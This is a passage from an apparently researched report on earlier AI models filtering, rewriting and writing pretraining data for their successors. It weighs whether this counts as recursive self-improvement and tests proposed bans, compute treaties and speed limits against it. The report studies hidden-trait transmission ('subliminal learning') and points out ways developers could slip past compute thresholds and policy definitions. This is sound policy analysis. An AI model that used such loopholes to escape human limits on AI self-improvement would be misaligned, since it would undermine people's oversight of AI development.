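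A newer experiment tests more directly whether rewrites pull a model away from human writing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, gave a 300-million-parameter model only 200 million tokens of web text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote each page up to 32 times in an encyclopedia style. Training on these rewrites made the new model better at predicting ordinary web pages. Its loss on unseen pages from the original web collection fell from 3.55 to 3.41 (a drop in perplexity from about 35 to 30). Kim and colleagues estimate that the rewrites helped as much as having 1.48 times as much human text. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of each page raised this to 1.80 times.

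The human pages stayed in the mixture throughout, and its proportions were tuned for each run, so the result supports adding rewritten text to human pages but doesn't show whether it could replace them. The rewriter may also have added information that wasn't in the original pages, though Kim and colleagues argue that this can't explain all of the benefit.

### Does a better generator make better data?

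Kang and colleagues also had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite the same pages, then trained billion-parameter models on 5 billion tokens, up to 20 percent of which came from the rewrites. The 8-billion-parameter model's rewrites were consistently better training data than the 3-billion model's. The 70-billion model's rewrites were no better than the 8-billion model's in question-and-answer form and consistently worse in encyclopedia style. Kang and colleagues suggest that the largest model's output might be less varied or have stylistic quirks, but they did not test this.

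DatologyAI's results had already levelled off at 3 billion parameters, so the minimum useful size is uncertain. Both teams tested only rewriting, so neither result shows that a small model could have written phi-4's reasoning exercises.

The usefulness of generated text may also depend on which model learns from it. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had several models write text without a prompt, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 5 million tokens from each. Its own text helped it most. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same series, came next, ahead of text from the more capable Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had trained differently. Text from a small Llama model helped least and often did harm. In the reverse experiment, the Llama model gained nothing extra from Qwen's text, so Qwen's text was not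 better for every model.

Samples that resembled a benchmark's questions helped no more than samples that did not, so similarity to the benchmark did not explain the gains. Predictability did not explain them either. At one setting, the small Qwen model could predict its own text and Llama's almost equally well, but only its own text improved its reasoning. Alemohammad and colleagues suspect that a model's own text strengthens abilities the model already has, which would explain why a model can improve by training on its own unchecked output without learning anything new.

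This ranking may not carry over to pretraining, because a model starts pretraining with no abilities to strengthen. In DatologyAI's pretraining experiments, the rewriter's model family made little difference. The ranking matters more for a developer who trains a nearly finished model on synthetic text.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

One surprising form of inheritance is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model, for example, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1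 models and also found it in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Another team found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

A developer can't remove such a trait by deleting passages about cats, because the data contains none. But the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a starting model. The usual explanation is that when two models have nearly the same parameters, training one to copy the other's output on any subject moves all its parameters towards the other's, including those responsible for the love of cats. In a model with different parameters, training on the same numbers produces different adjustments, and the trait is lost.

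A new pretraining run normally starts from random parameters, so the new model doesn't share starting parameters with the model that generated its data, even if the same company built both. A trait should therefore not pass between them through unrelated text in this way. This inference is weaker when a developer builds a new model from an old one's parameters, as Microsoft may have done with phi-2. It also doesn't cover post-training, where a company may well use one version of a model to produce examples for another version with the same pretrained base.

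These experiments all fine-tuned finished models, so their implications for pretraining on trillions of mixed tokens have to be inferred. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Pretraining adjusts all of a model's parameters, so if that attribution is right, there is even less reason to expect the effect in pretraining. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the explanation hard to check for the GPT models.

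A new model can learn traits that are visible in the text even if it doesn't share a starting point with the model that wrote it. If a generator keeps praising cats in its textbooks, or answers every question in the tone of a chat assistant, the new model can learn the habit just as it would from human authors. A developer can at least search the text for such habits before training on it.

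## Does this make each generation AI-trained?

Earlier models shape new ones by filtering pretraining data and writing some of it. Their contribution can be measured by the tokens they wrote, the computation they used, how much quality would drop without them, or the decisions they made. These four measures rank the documented cases differently.

In this table, the model-written share covers only text that developers knowingly had a model write.

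| Case | Earlier model and its role | Model-written share | Source of the content | What people decided | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3 (Meta) graded pages | None | Web pages | Grading scale and cut-off | MMLU from 33 to 37%, ARC from 46 to 57% |
| Llama 3 | Llama 2 (Meta) judged pages | None disclosed | Mostly web pages | Quality requirements and mixture | Unpublished |
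| DCLM-Baseline | GPT-4 (OpenAI) reportedly wrote most of half the filter's good examples | None | Web pages | Choice of examples and cut-off | Average from 37.5 to 41.0, compared with GPT-3-style examples |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | Llama 3.3 (Meta) picked keywords and graded pages | None | Mostly web pages | Which knowledge to remove, and cut-offs | Hazard test from 43.0 to 35.3% (lower is better) |
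| Nemotron-CC's 8B model | Models from Mistral and Nvidia graded and rewrote pages | About 14% | Web pages, partly restated | Prompts and quality levels | Average from 55.8 to 56.7 for rewriting good pages |
| Kimi K2 | An unnamed model rewrote text | Undisclosed | Existing documents, partly restated | Prompts and number of rewrites | SimpleQA from 23.76 to 28.94 in an early test |
| Trinity Large | Unnamed models rewrote text | About 40% | Mostly web pages, partly restated | Methods and mixture | No comparison |
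| phi-1 | GPT-4 graded code and GPT-3.5 wrote textbooks (both OpenAI) | About 14% | Public code, GPT-3.5's memory | Topics, readers and constraints | HumanEval from 12 to 45% in a smaller version |
| phi-4 | Models including GPT-4o (OpenAI) graded, rewrote and wrote text | At least 55% | Human seeds, the generators' memory | 50 types of dataset, and mixture | No comparison without synthetic text |
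| GPT-5 | o3 (OpenAI) wrote a curriculum | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unpublished |

The gains come from different tests and from models of different sizes, so they don't show which method works best. In six of the ten cases, at least one of the earlier models came from another organisation. Only Llama 3 and GPT-5 are clear cases of a developer using its own earlier model to prepare pretraining data for that model's successor.

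### Counting tokens

Measured by tokens written by AI, phi-4 is the most AI-trained model in the table. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu look entirely human-trained by this measure, although Llama 3's grades determined which 9 percent of the crawl went into the dataset.

An estimated 14 percent of the training text for Su and colleagues' model was synthetic. They took 7.2 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens from Nemotron-CC, which is about 30 percent synthetic. The estimate assumes they drew evenly on the corpus, but they weighted some parts more heavily than others.

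A token count also doesn't show where the content came from. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes using a model to improve web pages that quality filters had discarded, then mixing the results with ordinary web text in equal parts. Half of such a mixture is model-written, but its facts come largely from people's web pages. If the railway engineer's page went through this process, every word of the new version would count as AI text, even if it kept the figure of six millimetres.

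### AI text that arrives in the crawl

The zeros in the table leave out text that people wrote with chatbots and then published. Crawlers collect it along with everything else, usually without a label. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best academic estimate of its extent, based on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The sample excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. In the last snapshot, about 24 percent of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The paper's growth rates imply that the share was about 11 percent in January 2025 and about 2 percent in early 2023.

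Programs that detect AI text make many mistakes, so the researchers had to correct for them. In its simplest form, the correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 20 percent of pages, wrongly flags 3 percent of human pages and catches 73 percent of AI pages. The true share of AI pages is then (20 − 3)/(73 − 3), or about 24 percent. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate from pages crawled before 2022, on which almost any flag had to be wrong, and the detection rate from collections of labelled text. In their full model, the error rates vary with a page's language, length and type of website.

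The estimate's 95 percent interval, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, looks too narrow. One of the two detectors was hardly better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends mainly on the other. For languages other than English, the only labelled AI text came from models of about 2023, and the detector catches an estimated 36 percent of it. The figure for English-only pages, 32.8 percent, is more reliable.

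An older study, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), found that only 4.3 percent of 10,479 random sites from Common Crawl's 2020 to 2025 archives consisted mainly of model-written text. This is compatible with the newer study's result, because the older study didn't count sites with a smaller share of such text, and part of its period predates chatbots.

Neither figure is a share of training tokens. Visokay and colleagues count a page even if a chatbot only polished it, and developers discard most pages before training. Quality filters might lower the share, since only about 6 percent of pages on .edu and .gov sites contain AI text, compared with 29.5 percent on .com sites. But filters might also raise it, because FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores pages higher after a model has restyled them, and DCLM's favours text worded like chat answers.

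Whichever effect is stronger, a developer who trains on a recent crawl will almost certainly train on some AI text. Even Llama 3 can't have scored exactly zero on the token test, because Meta added recent web pages during the training run. By that test, no recent model trained on the open web is free of AI-written text, even if its developer never asked a model to write any.

### Counting computation

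By the rules of thumb given earlier, writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on one takes 6. For Nemotron-CC's 12-billion-parameter rewriter and the 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on its output:

writing: 2 × 12 billion × 1.9 trillion ≈ 4.6 × 10²² FLOP

training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Writing the text took about 6 percent as much computation as training the model. Counting the computation used to read the source pages brings the total to the 15 percent mentioned earlier.

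Meta did not publish how many documents Llama 2 judged for Llama 3, so this calculation assumes a number. Wang and colleagues say the judge was the 70-billion-parameter version. If it judged a million documents, at 1,500 tokens each including the instructions and the answer, it used about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Earlier model's work | FLOP | Training run | FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 writes phi-1's textbooks | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | phi-1 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 88% |
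| Mistral NeMo writes Nemotron-CC's synthetic text | 4.6 × 10²² | 8-billion-parameter model | 7.2 × 10²³ | 6% |
| The same text | 4.6 × 10²² | A model like the largest Llama 3 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 judges a million documents | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | The largest Llama 3 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.0006% |

A hundred million judgements would still have used less than 0.1 percent of Llama 3's training compute. Scoring the whole crawl with the small classifier adds little. FineWeb-Edu's classifier used about 0.02 percent of the chip-hours that the main training run of the largest Llama 3 model would take at the speed Meta reports.

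The weakness of this test is that a developer could make a model less "AI-trained" just by making it bigger. In the third row, the same rewritten pages count for 6 percent in a small model and 0.1 percent in a large one. A legal threshold based on this ratio would be easiest for the companies that train the largest models to stay under.

### Taking the earlier model away

One could instead measure how much worse the new model would be without its predecessor's help. By this measure, phi-1.5 depended heavily on synthetic text, because a version trained without it did no better than guessing at school arithmetic. FineWeb-Edu's filter brought larger gains on its tests than Nemotron-CC's rewrites of good pages did on theirs, so a method that adds no AI-written tokens can matter more than one that produced over a trillion.

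The answer also depends on what would replace the earlier model. For example, the gain listed for DCLM is measured against another learned filter rather than unfiltered text.

People could also do the annotator's work. At two minutes a page, grading FineWeb-Edu's 460,000 sample pages would take about 15,000 hours, or eight people working for a year. A large company could easily pay for this, though people's grades would differ from the model's, and the resulting corpus might be better or worse. Replacing the models that write text would be much harder. Nemotron-CC's synthetic text comes to about 1.4 trillion words, which would take 700,000 people a year to write at 1,000 words an hour.

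With enough computing power, a developer might not need the filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that training on raw Common Crawl would eventually give better results than any of the filters tested, but that this could take up to about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 26,000 times the compute used for the largest Llama 3. The projection extends far beyond any run in the experiments and assumes one standard type of model and no synthetic text. If it holds, filters add nothing that a model couldn't eventually get from the unfiltered web, but they save so much compute that developers today still depend on them.

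### Who decides

People set the goal, wrote the prompts and chose the data mixture in every case where the developer describes these steps, so by that standard none of these models is AI-trained.

But an annotator can steer a corpus with very little input. A grade from 0 to 5 carries at most log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.6, so the 460,000 grades behind FineWeb-Edu hold at most 1.2 million bits, or about 150 kilobytes. A classifier trained on those grades filtered 15 trillion tokens. At four characters a token, those tokens are about 60 terabytes of text, 400 million times the size of the grades.

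The people at Hugging Face steered the corpus with even less information, a prompt of a few kilobytes at most. The amount of information therefore doesn't show who was in control. A better test is whether the annotator chose differently from the people who instructed it. To some extent it did, since the students who applied the same prompt graded more strictly. Some pages probably got into FineWeb-Edu because the model was more lenient than people would have been.

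Generators also make a huge number of small decisions. Mistral NeMo selected which facts on a page to keep, and phi-4's generators criticised and revised their own exercises. People set the standard in both cases but could check only a tiny sample of the results.

Developers might hand over larger decisions too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a comparison Anthropic ran between its own models and human researchers in making AI research decisions. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. The comparison does not show that models choose any developer's data mixture. If models start to do so, the decision test will give a different answer even if the share of synthetic tokens stays the same.

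phi-1 and Nemotron-CC's model show how far the tests can disagree. An earlier model wrote about 14 percent of the text for each. Yet the ratio of writing to training compute is 88 percent for one and 6 percent for the other, and the AI steps were worth over 30 points on phi-1's main test but about one point on Nemotron-CC's. People made the main decisions for both. Calling both models AI-trained, or neither, would hide most of what distinguishes them.

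### A loop without a self

One can argue that AI already improves AI, even if no model rewrites itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing a training method or building a benchmark. If progress in AI lets machines take over human tasks, they can take over these too, and each task they take over speeds up the development of better AI.

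In this account, improvement happens across many loosely connected tools, companies and people. No single system has to improve itself, and the tools can be fixed products that each do one job. Drexler wrote that the mechanisms behind a possible intelligence explosion were "already in operation". His examples were programs that searched for better network designs, but he also listed training corpora among things AI could help improve.

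Data preparation fits Drexler's account well. In that account, the technology improves even if the particular system does not, so the fact that Mistral NeMo did not improve itself is not an objection. Developers describe the process in similar terms, such as Bubeck's remark about a recursive loop and the "learned flywheel" of Su and colleagues.

Companies have reasons to advertise such a loop, but OpenAI's legal filings support the basic claim. o3 wrote some of the text used to train GPT-5, and GPT-5 then generated training text for GPT-5.2.

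Drexler expected people to keep directing AI development, with their work shifting from technical implementation to describing tasks and judging results. This is roughly what people do when they write a rephrasing prompt and compare benchmark scores. He also thought rapid improvement of this kind would be easier to control than a single self-modifying agent.

### People using a tool

The opposing view is that people improve AI, using existing models as one of their tools. Programmers normally use an earlier compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, to build a new one, but few would say that compilers improve themselves. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if "recursive self-improvement" means only that a technology contributes to its own improvement, the term could apply to almost any technology in history.

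In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) define self-improving AI as a system that improves itself without human involvement. In co-improvement, people build the first system and then work with it on further research, so that both get better at research. They argue that developers should aim for co-improvement because it would be faster and safer.

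By these definitions, none of the documented pipelines is self-improving, and most aren't co-improvement either. Mistral NeMo processed many pages under fixed instructions, much as a text-extraction program does. It did not suggest a better prompt or discuss which pages to rewrite.

Their own table of how researchers use the term complicates this. It lists synthetic data creation as a form of self-improvement in which the model's parameters and training data can change while its objective, architecture and code stay fixed. It also lists ordinary pretraining, since a model updates its own parameters. They reserve "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs successively more capable versions of itself and can change all five. They call that vision theoretical, but describe synthetic data and model-based judging as standard in leading models.

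The comparison with a compiler works best for annotators and for rewriters that stay close to the source. It works less well for phi-4 or for o3's curriculum, because a generator writing exercises from memory determines much of what the new model learns, while a compiler doesn't supply the ideas in the program it compiles. Even so, the people who commissioned the exercises could stop, change the prompt or discard the results. Data preparation is a feedback loop in the sense that the output of one generation becomes an input to the next. Whether it deserves the more dramatic name depends a good deal on whether the loop gets stronger.

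### Does the loop compound?

A loop compounds if each improvement causes a further improvement at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, call the stronger case self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stop growing. In simplified form, their condition is:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

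"Efficiency" here means how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the first term is about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so the third term is 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

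Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain per index point is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clearly measurable benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9 percent per point, compounded, while 15 percent per point would have required more than a ninefold gain. At 9 percent, each index point leads to about 0.6 of another, and the total effect of one point levels off at a little over 2.

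The researchers call the calculation very rough. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high but that the effect of each point is growing, so the condition could soon be met. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a similar threshold and concludes that a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold, for example because companies buy more chips. The speed of recent progress is therefore weak evidence of whether the threshold has been crossed.

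These estimates cover AI research as a whole, and gains from preparing pretraining data are probably among the least likely to compound. Cunningham and colleagues write that pretraining filtering "seems to be a one-time boost". For example, models trained on FineWeb-Edu needed one-eighth as much text to reach the same MMLU score as models trained on the next-best open corpus. That saving equals nearly two years of progress if efficiency triples each year, but a better filter can't repeat the part that came from removing advertisements and keyword lists, because they are already gone.

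Rephrasing has a similar limit. For gains to compound across generations, each better model would have to produce better training data for the next, but DatologyAI and Kang et al. both found that increasing the rewriter's size soon stopped improving the data.

New exercises and explanations are the most likely exception. A model that can solve harder problems can write correct solutions to them, which may teach the next model to solve even harder ones. Cunningham and colleagues see more room for automation in post-training data, where models could help design the environments used to train later models. A direct test for pretraining would be to have successive generations of a model each write a version of the same curriculum, train otherwise identical models on each version, and see whether the gains keep growing. OpenAI has the models to run this test but has published no such comparison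 for the curriculum o3 wrote for GPT-5.

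## How existing ban proposals would apply

Several published proposals would restrict the use of AI to build better AI. They are mainly meant for future systems that do AI research on their own, but some of their wording also covers the data preparation that developers do today. This section applies the proposals to four such practices: filtering for quality with a classifier trained on a language model's ratings (FineWeb-Edu), rephrasing existing text (Nemotron-CC), generating new text (phi-1's textbooks) and filtering out hazardous material (*Deep Ignorance*).

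### A "major role" in improving AI

The broadest wording comes from *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024. The plan is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for at least 20 years. One of its conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". ControlAI wants people to be able to supervise any feedback loop in which AI systems improve one another, and it wants to stop anyone from using AI to break through the other limits on AI development.

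The condition rules out AI that plays "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". A programmer may still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to correct typos or write trivial functions, but a language model may not train itself by optimising its own parameters. Data preparation falls somewhere between these examples.

Writing text from scratch is the easiest practice to judge. phi-1.5 depended so heavily on synthetic text that the role of the model that wrote it can hardly have been minor. The condition would therefore bar the method, at least at the scale of the phi models. It might allow a few thousand synthetic practice problems in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

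It is harder to judge whether a model that rephrases pretraining data plays a major role. Nemotron-CC's rewriter wrote over a trillion tokens, which suggests a major role, but those tokens raised scores only slightly. Whether Llama 3 had a major role in FineWeb-Edu depends on whether one counts the computation it used or the pages that were excluded. ProX, in which a model writes small programs to edit web pages, closely resembles Copilot's typo correction. Each edit is trivial, but a new model then trains on a whole corpus of edited pages.

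It is also unclear whether a hazard filter "improves" a model by removing knowledge. If improving a model means making it more capable, the ban doesn't cover the filter. If improving also includes making a model safer, Llama 3.3's role in *Deep Ignorance* was about as major as Llama 3's in FineWeb-Edu. ControlAI presumably doesn't want to ban such filters.

The policy that implements the condition adds a further qualifier, prohibiting AIs that improve other AIs "(at machine speed)", according to the list of the plan's headings in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024) by David Wood, who writes the blog dw2. A rewriter works at machine speed, since it produces text faster than anyone could read it. But the phrase could also refer to the whole loop from one generation of models to the next, which takes months of human work. On that reading, none of the four practices would be fast enough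 to be prohibited.

Soon after publication, a critic objected that any line between major and minor roles will be too strict for governments to adopt or too weak to be useful. Suppose Copilot writes a function that searches for the best training settings. The programmer could have written it too, but much more slowly, and it is unclear how much time Copilot must save before its role becomes major. AI companies would also press for the loosest possible reading, because the rule hinders their research. The critic would drop the condition and keep the plan's other limits, such as the one on AI that can break out of its environment.

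Data preparation supports both halves of the objection. Read strictly, the condition would have barred nearly every model in this report, including small academic ones. Read loosely, it would let a company use one model to grade pages, another to rewrite them and a third to write exercises, and call each contribution minor.

ControlAI replies that the policy covers only found systems, which people obtain by mathematical optimization instead of writing them. In its view, this leaves most harmless software alone and restricts a very small part of all AI activity. But nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, is a found system.

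For pretraining data, that answer seems right. The limit to found systems would exempt FineWeb's hand-written punctuation rules and the MinHash program that removes copies, but not the learned filters, which are also products of optimization. These include FineWeb-Edu's linear regression, DCLM's fastText classifier, and the logistic regression that OpenAI used to filter the web for GPT-3 in 2020. Only the word "major" could then keep the policy from covering a filter that involved no chat model.

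The limit would also have the odd effect of exempting the word-matching "strong" hazard filter in *Deep Ignorance*, even though a found system picked the words. A developer could get around the policy by having a language model write a list or a set of rules, then running those without the model.

### Autonomy and human approval

ControlAI has since built a political campaign on the plan. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes policy briefs for individual countries and draft bills for the United Kingdom and the United States. A later ControlAI brief opposes "autonomous self-improvement", a much narrower target than AIs improving AIs.

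The word "autonomous" would probably exempt all four practices as developers carry them out now, since people still make the main decisions. The reinforcement learning that Yu and Xiong used to train their rewriters comes closest to being an exception, because nobody approves each adjustment. But people designed the reward and started the process, so it is still very different from a system that improves itself unprompted.

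A statement by Chinese and Western scientists has a similar effect. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed several red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". They extended this to creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

That extension matters for data preparation because Llama 2, when it judged pages for Llama 3, was helping to create a more capable system rather than improving itself. But Meta's staff approved the work and did most of it, so the proposed ban would clearly have allowed Llama 3 and the other documented cases.

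The assistance requirement could become important later. If a company let a model choose the sources, write the prompts, test the mixtures and start the training run, a manager's signature would be approval but hardly assistance. The statement does not define how much assistance is enough. A developer who wanted to comply with little effort could have a person write one sentence of instructions, which is the length of the Wikipedia-style prompt in *Rephrasing the Web*.

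### Compute limits and approved methods

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. It would limit the computation used for training and restrict research into better methods, whether a person or an AI system came up with them.

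The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who are present at the facility. Smaller runs need no approval. If developers trained some of the models from earlier sections again under the agreement, the limits would apply as follows, by the usual rule of thumb:

| Model | Training FLOP | Treatment |
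|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | No approval needed |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 2.3 × 10²² | Approval needed |
| Nemotron-CC's 8-billion-parameter model | 7.2 × 10²³ | Approval needed |
| phi-4 | 8.4 × 10²³ | Approval needed |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Largest Llama 3 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Banned |

The amount of AI-written text in a model's training data does not affect whether the model exceeds the Strict Threshold. phi-4, which trained mostly on model-written text, is just under the threshold, while the largest Llama 3, for which Llama 2 was used only to judge pages, exceeds it by a factor of 38.

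Preparing the data doesn't count towards these totals, because the draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters, and grading, rewriting or writing text doesn't change a model's parameters. The articles on definitions and training don't mention distillation, synthetic text or the computation a generator uses. Training a quality classifier would count as a separate, very small run.

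This leaves a gap, because the agreement lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Using the largest Llama 3 to write a trillion tokens for a new, smaller model would take 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost as much as the whole Strict Threshold. The new model's total would include neither this compute nor the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.

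Someone could produce a large corpus of rephrased text without breaking any of the draft's chip rules, which leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At the speed Meta reached in training, 16 chips perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to write more than 12 trillion tokens. Generating text is slower than training, but at a tenth of that speed the chips would still produce over a trillion tokens a year.

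The research restrictions partly close the gap. The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes data curation and data generation. A closely related treaty draft restricts improvements to these methods if they would make models more capable or AI development more efficient. An international body would sort such research into a controlled class, which it would monitor, and a banned class. The ban would also cover publishing or teaching the banned research.

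A new data recipe that raises scores fits this definition well. DatologyAI's search for better ways to rewrite web pages and the experiments behind FineWeb-Edu's filter would both be restricted research. Scher and colleagues argue that without restrictions on research, a fixed limit on computation would soon allow dangerous models, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. Better data, such as FineWeb-Edu, also reduces the computation needed.

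Reusing an old method is different because it does not improve the method. For example, a company that applied Nemotron-CC's five prompts to next month's crawl would be producing new data with a known method. For a training run above 10²² FLOP, the method would also have to be on a whitelist. The draft does not list the approved methods, so an old method would be permitted in such a run only if the treaty's technical body includes it.

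It is hard to tell a known recipe from a new one. Adding a sixth prompt to Nemotron-CC's five might count as an improvement, and so might raising FineWeb-Edu's cut-off or replacing Mistral NeMo with a better rewriter. The draft also excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting", so a company could argue that a rephrasing prompt is excluded. The argument is weak, because the rephrased text helps determine a new model's parameters, but the definition would be clearer if it covered this case.

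Enforcement would also be harder for data recipes than for most other methods. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, which is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Many more people can write a rephrasing prompt. Testing one requires a training run, but a small run may be enough. Most of DatologyAI's experiments used about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, an amount 16 H100 chips could complete in around two hours at the rate the draft assumes.

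Inspectors would find it easier to detect synthetic text than to detect filtering by a model. Before a monitored run, the developer has to hand over all the training code and give supervised access to all the training data. A trillion tokens of questions and answers in the same clear style would be easy to notice. A corpus filtered with FineWeb-Edu's classifier consists of ordinary web pages, and nothing on those pages would show that a model had helped select them. The technical body is allowed to ask for further documents, so it could request the filtering code, but it would have to think of doing so.

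This wording would restrict hazard filters less than ControlAI's would. A filter that removes knowledge of weapons makes a model neither more capable nor cheaper to train, so the related treaty draft would not restrict research on it. Above 10²² FLOP, the technique would still need to be on the whitelist. The technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, and a hazard filter would be a natural candidate.

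### Counting the earlier models

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre also proposes limits on computation, but he deals with synthetic text directly. He writes that AI is "contributing more and more to its own improvement" and that a runaway process has arguably begun. He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and change what counts towards the total.

Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed a model, including data preparation, as part of its training compute. If another AI system produced part of the input, he also counts that system's training, and so on back through earlier models. He explicitly applies this to distillation, so the total for a distilled model includes the training of the larger model that supplied its synthetic data.

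If the largest Llama 3 model wrote text for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, counting the larger model's training compute would raise the small model's total from 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to about 3.9 × 10²⁵, more than fifty times as much. A developer could no longer keep a model's official total low by having a much larger predecessor write its training data.

Aguirre's definition seems to cover filters too, because Llama 3's grades changed which pages reached the models trained on FineWeb-Edu. If the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that gave the grades trained on about 15 trillion tokens, its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 1,700 times as much as that of each small model used to test the filter. Using a few hundred thousand of its grades would add that whole amount to a new model's total. The same rule would apply to filters that remove hazardous material to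 make a model safer. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, which were filtered this way, Llama 3.3 would add a similar amount, about 280 times their own training compute.

None of the models in this comparison comes near Aguirre's cap, so he would allow all four practices. But his method would slow a long chain of models that each prepare data for the next. If each generation's own training run took 10²⁶ FLOP, the tenth generation's cumulative total would reach the cap, even though its own run was no larger than the first, and the eleventh's would exceed it. Of these proposals, his probably comes closest to limiting the loop itself.

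An exception could undo much of this. Aguirre stops the count "where a human has provided a significant change to the input". A person who rewrote a model-written textbook by hand would presumably meet that condition. Aguirre does not settle whether an engineer meets it by writing a prompt, setting a cut-off or deleting a tenth of the output. If those steps are enough, developers using most of the documented pipelines would go back to counting only the new model's own training. If they aren't, people might have to revise billions of documents one by one before a developer could leave the generator out of the count.

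The count also depends on records that developers may not have. For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia would need training figures from Alibaba, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it could not identify which chatbots wrote the AI text in its crawl. A regulator would have to accept rough estimates or ignore the more distant ancestors.

### Speed limits

Other proposals would slow AI-driven improvement without prohibiting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. A company could keep using its models to filter, rephrase and write text as long as the overall pace of recursive self-improvement stayed within the limit the industry had agreed on.

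The think tank IFP focuses on giving the American government better information. It recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that would advise officials and companies. Rules like these could make developers disclose how they use models to prepare data, but would not stop them from doing it.

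A speed limit avoids the argument over what counts as a major role, but it needs a measure of speed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. The share of synthetic text in pretraining data would be a poor signal, since phi-4 has a far higher share than more capable models. Comparing the gains from successive generators would be more useful, but no developer has published such a comparison.

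Wood considers a worldwide pause on all improvements to general AI systems, which would be stricter than any of these proposals. A pause would make data preparation irrelevant, because there would be no new model to prepare data for. He prefers to begin with specific restrictions like those in *A Narrow Path*, partly because a complete halt would undermine the promise that safer AI can still bring large benefits.

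### Verdicts on the four practices

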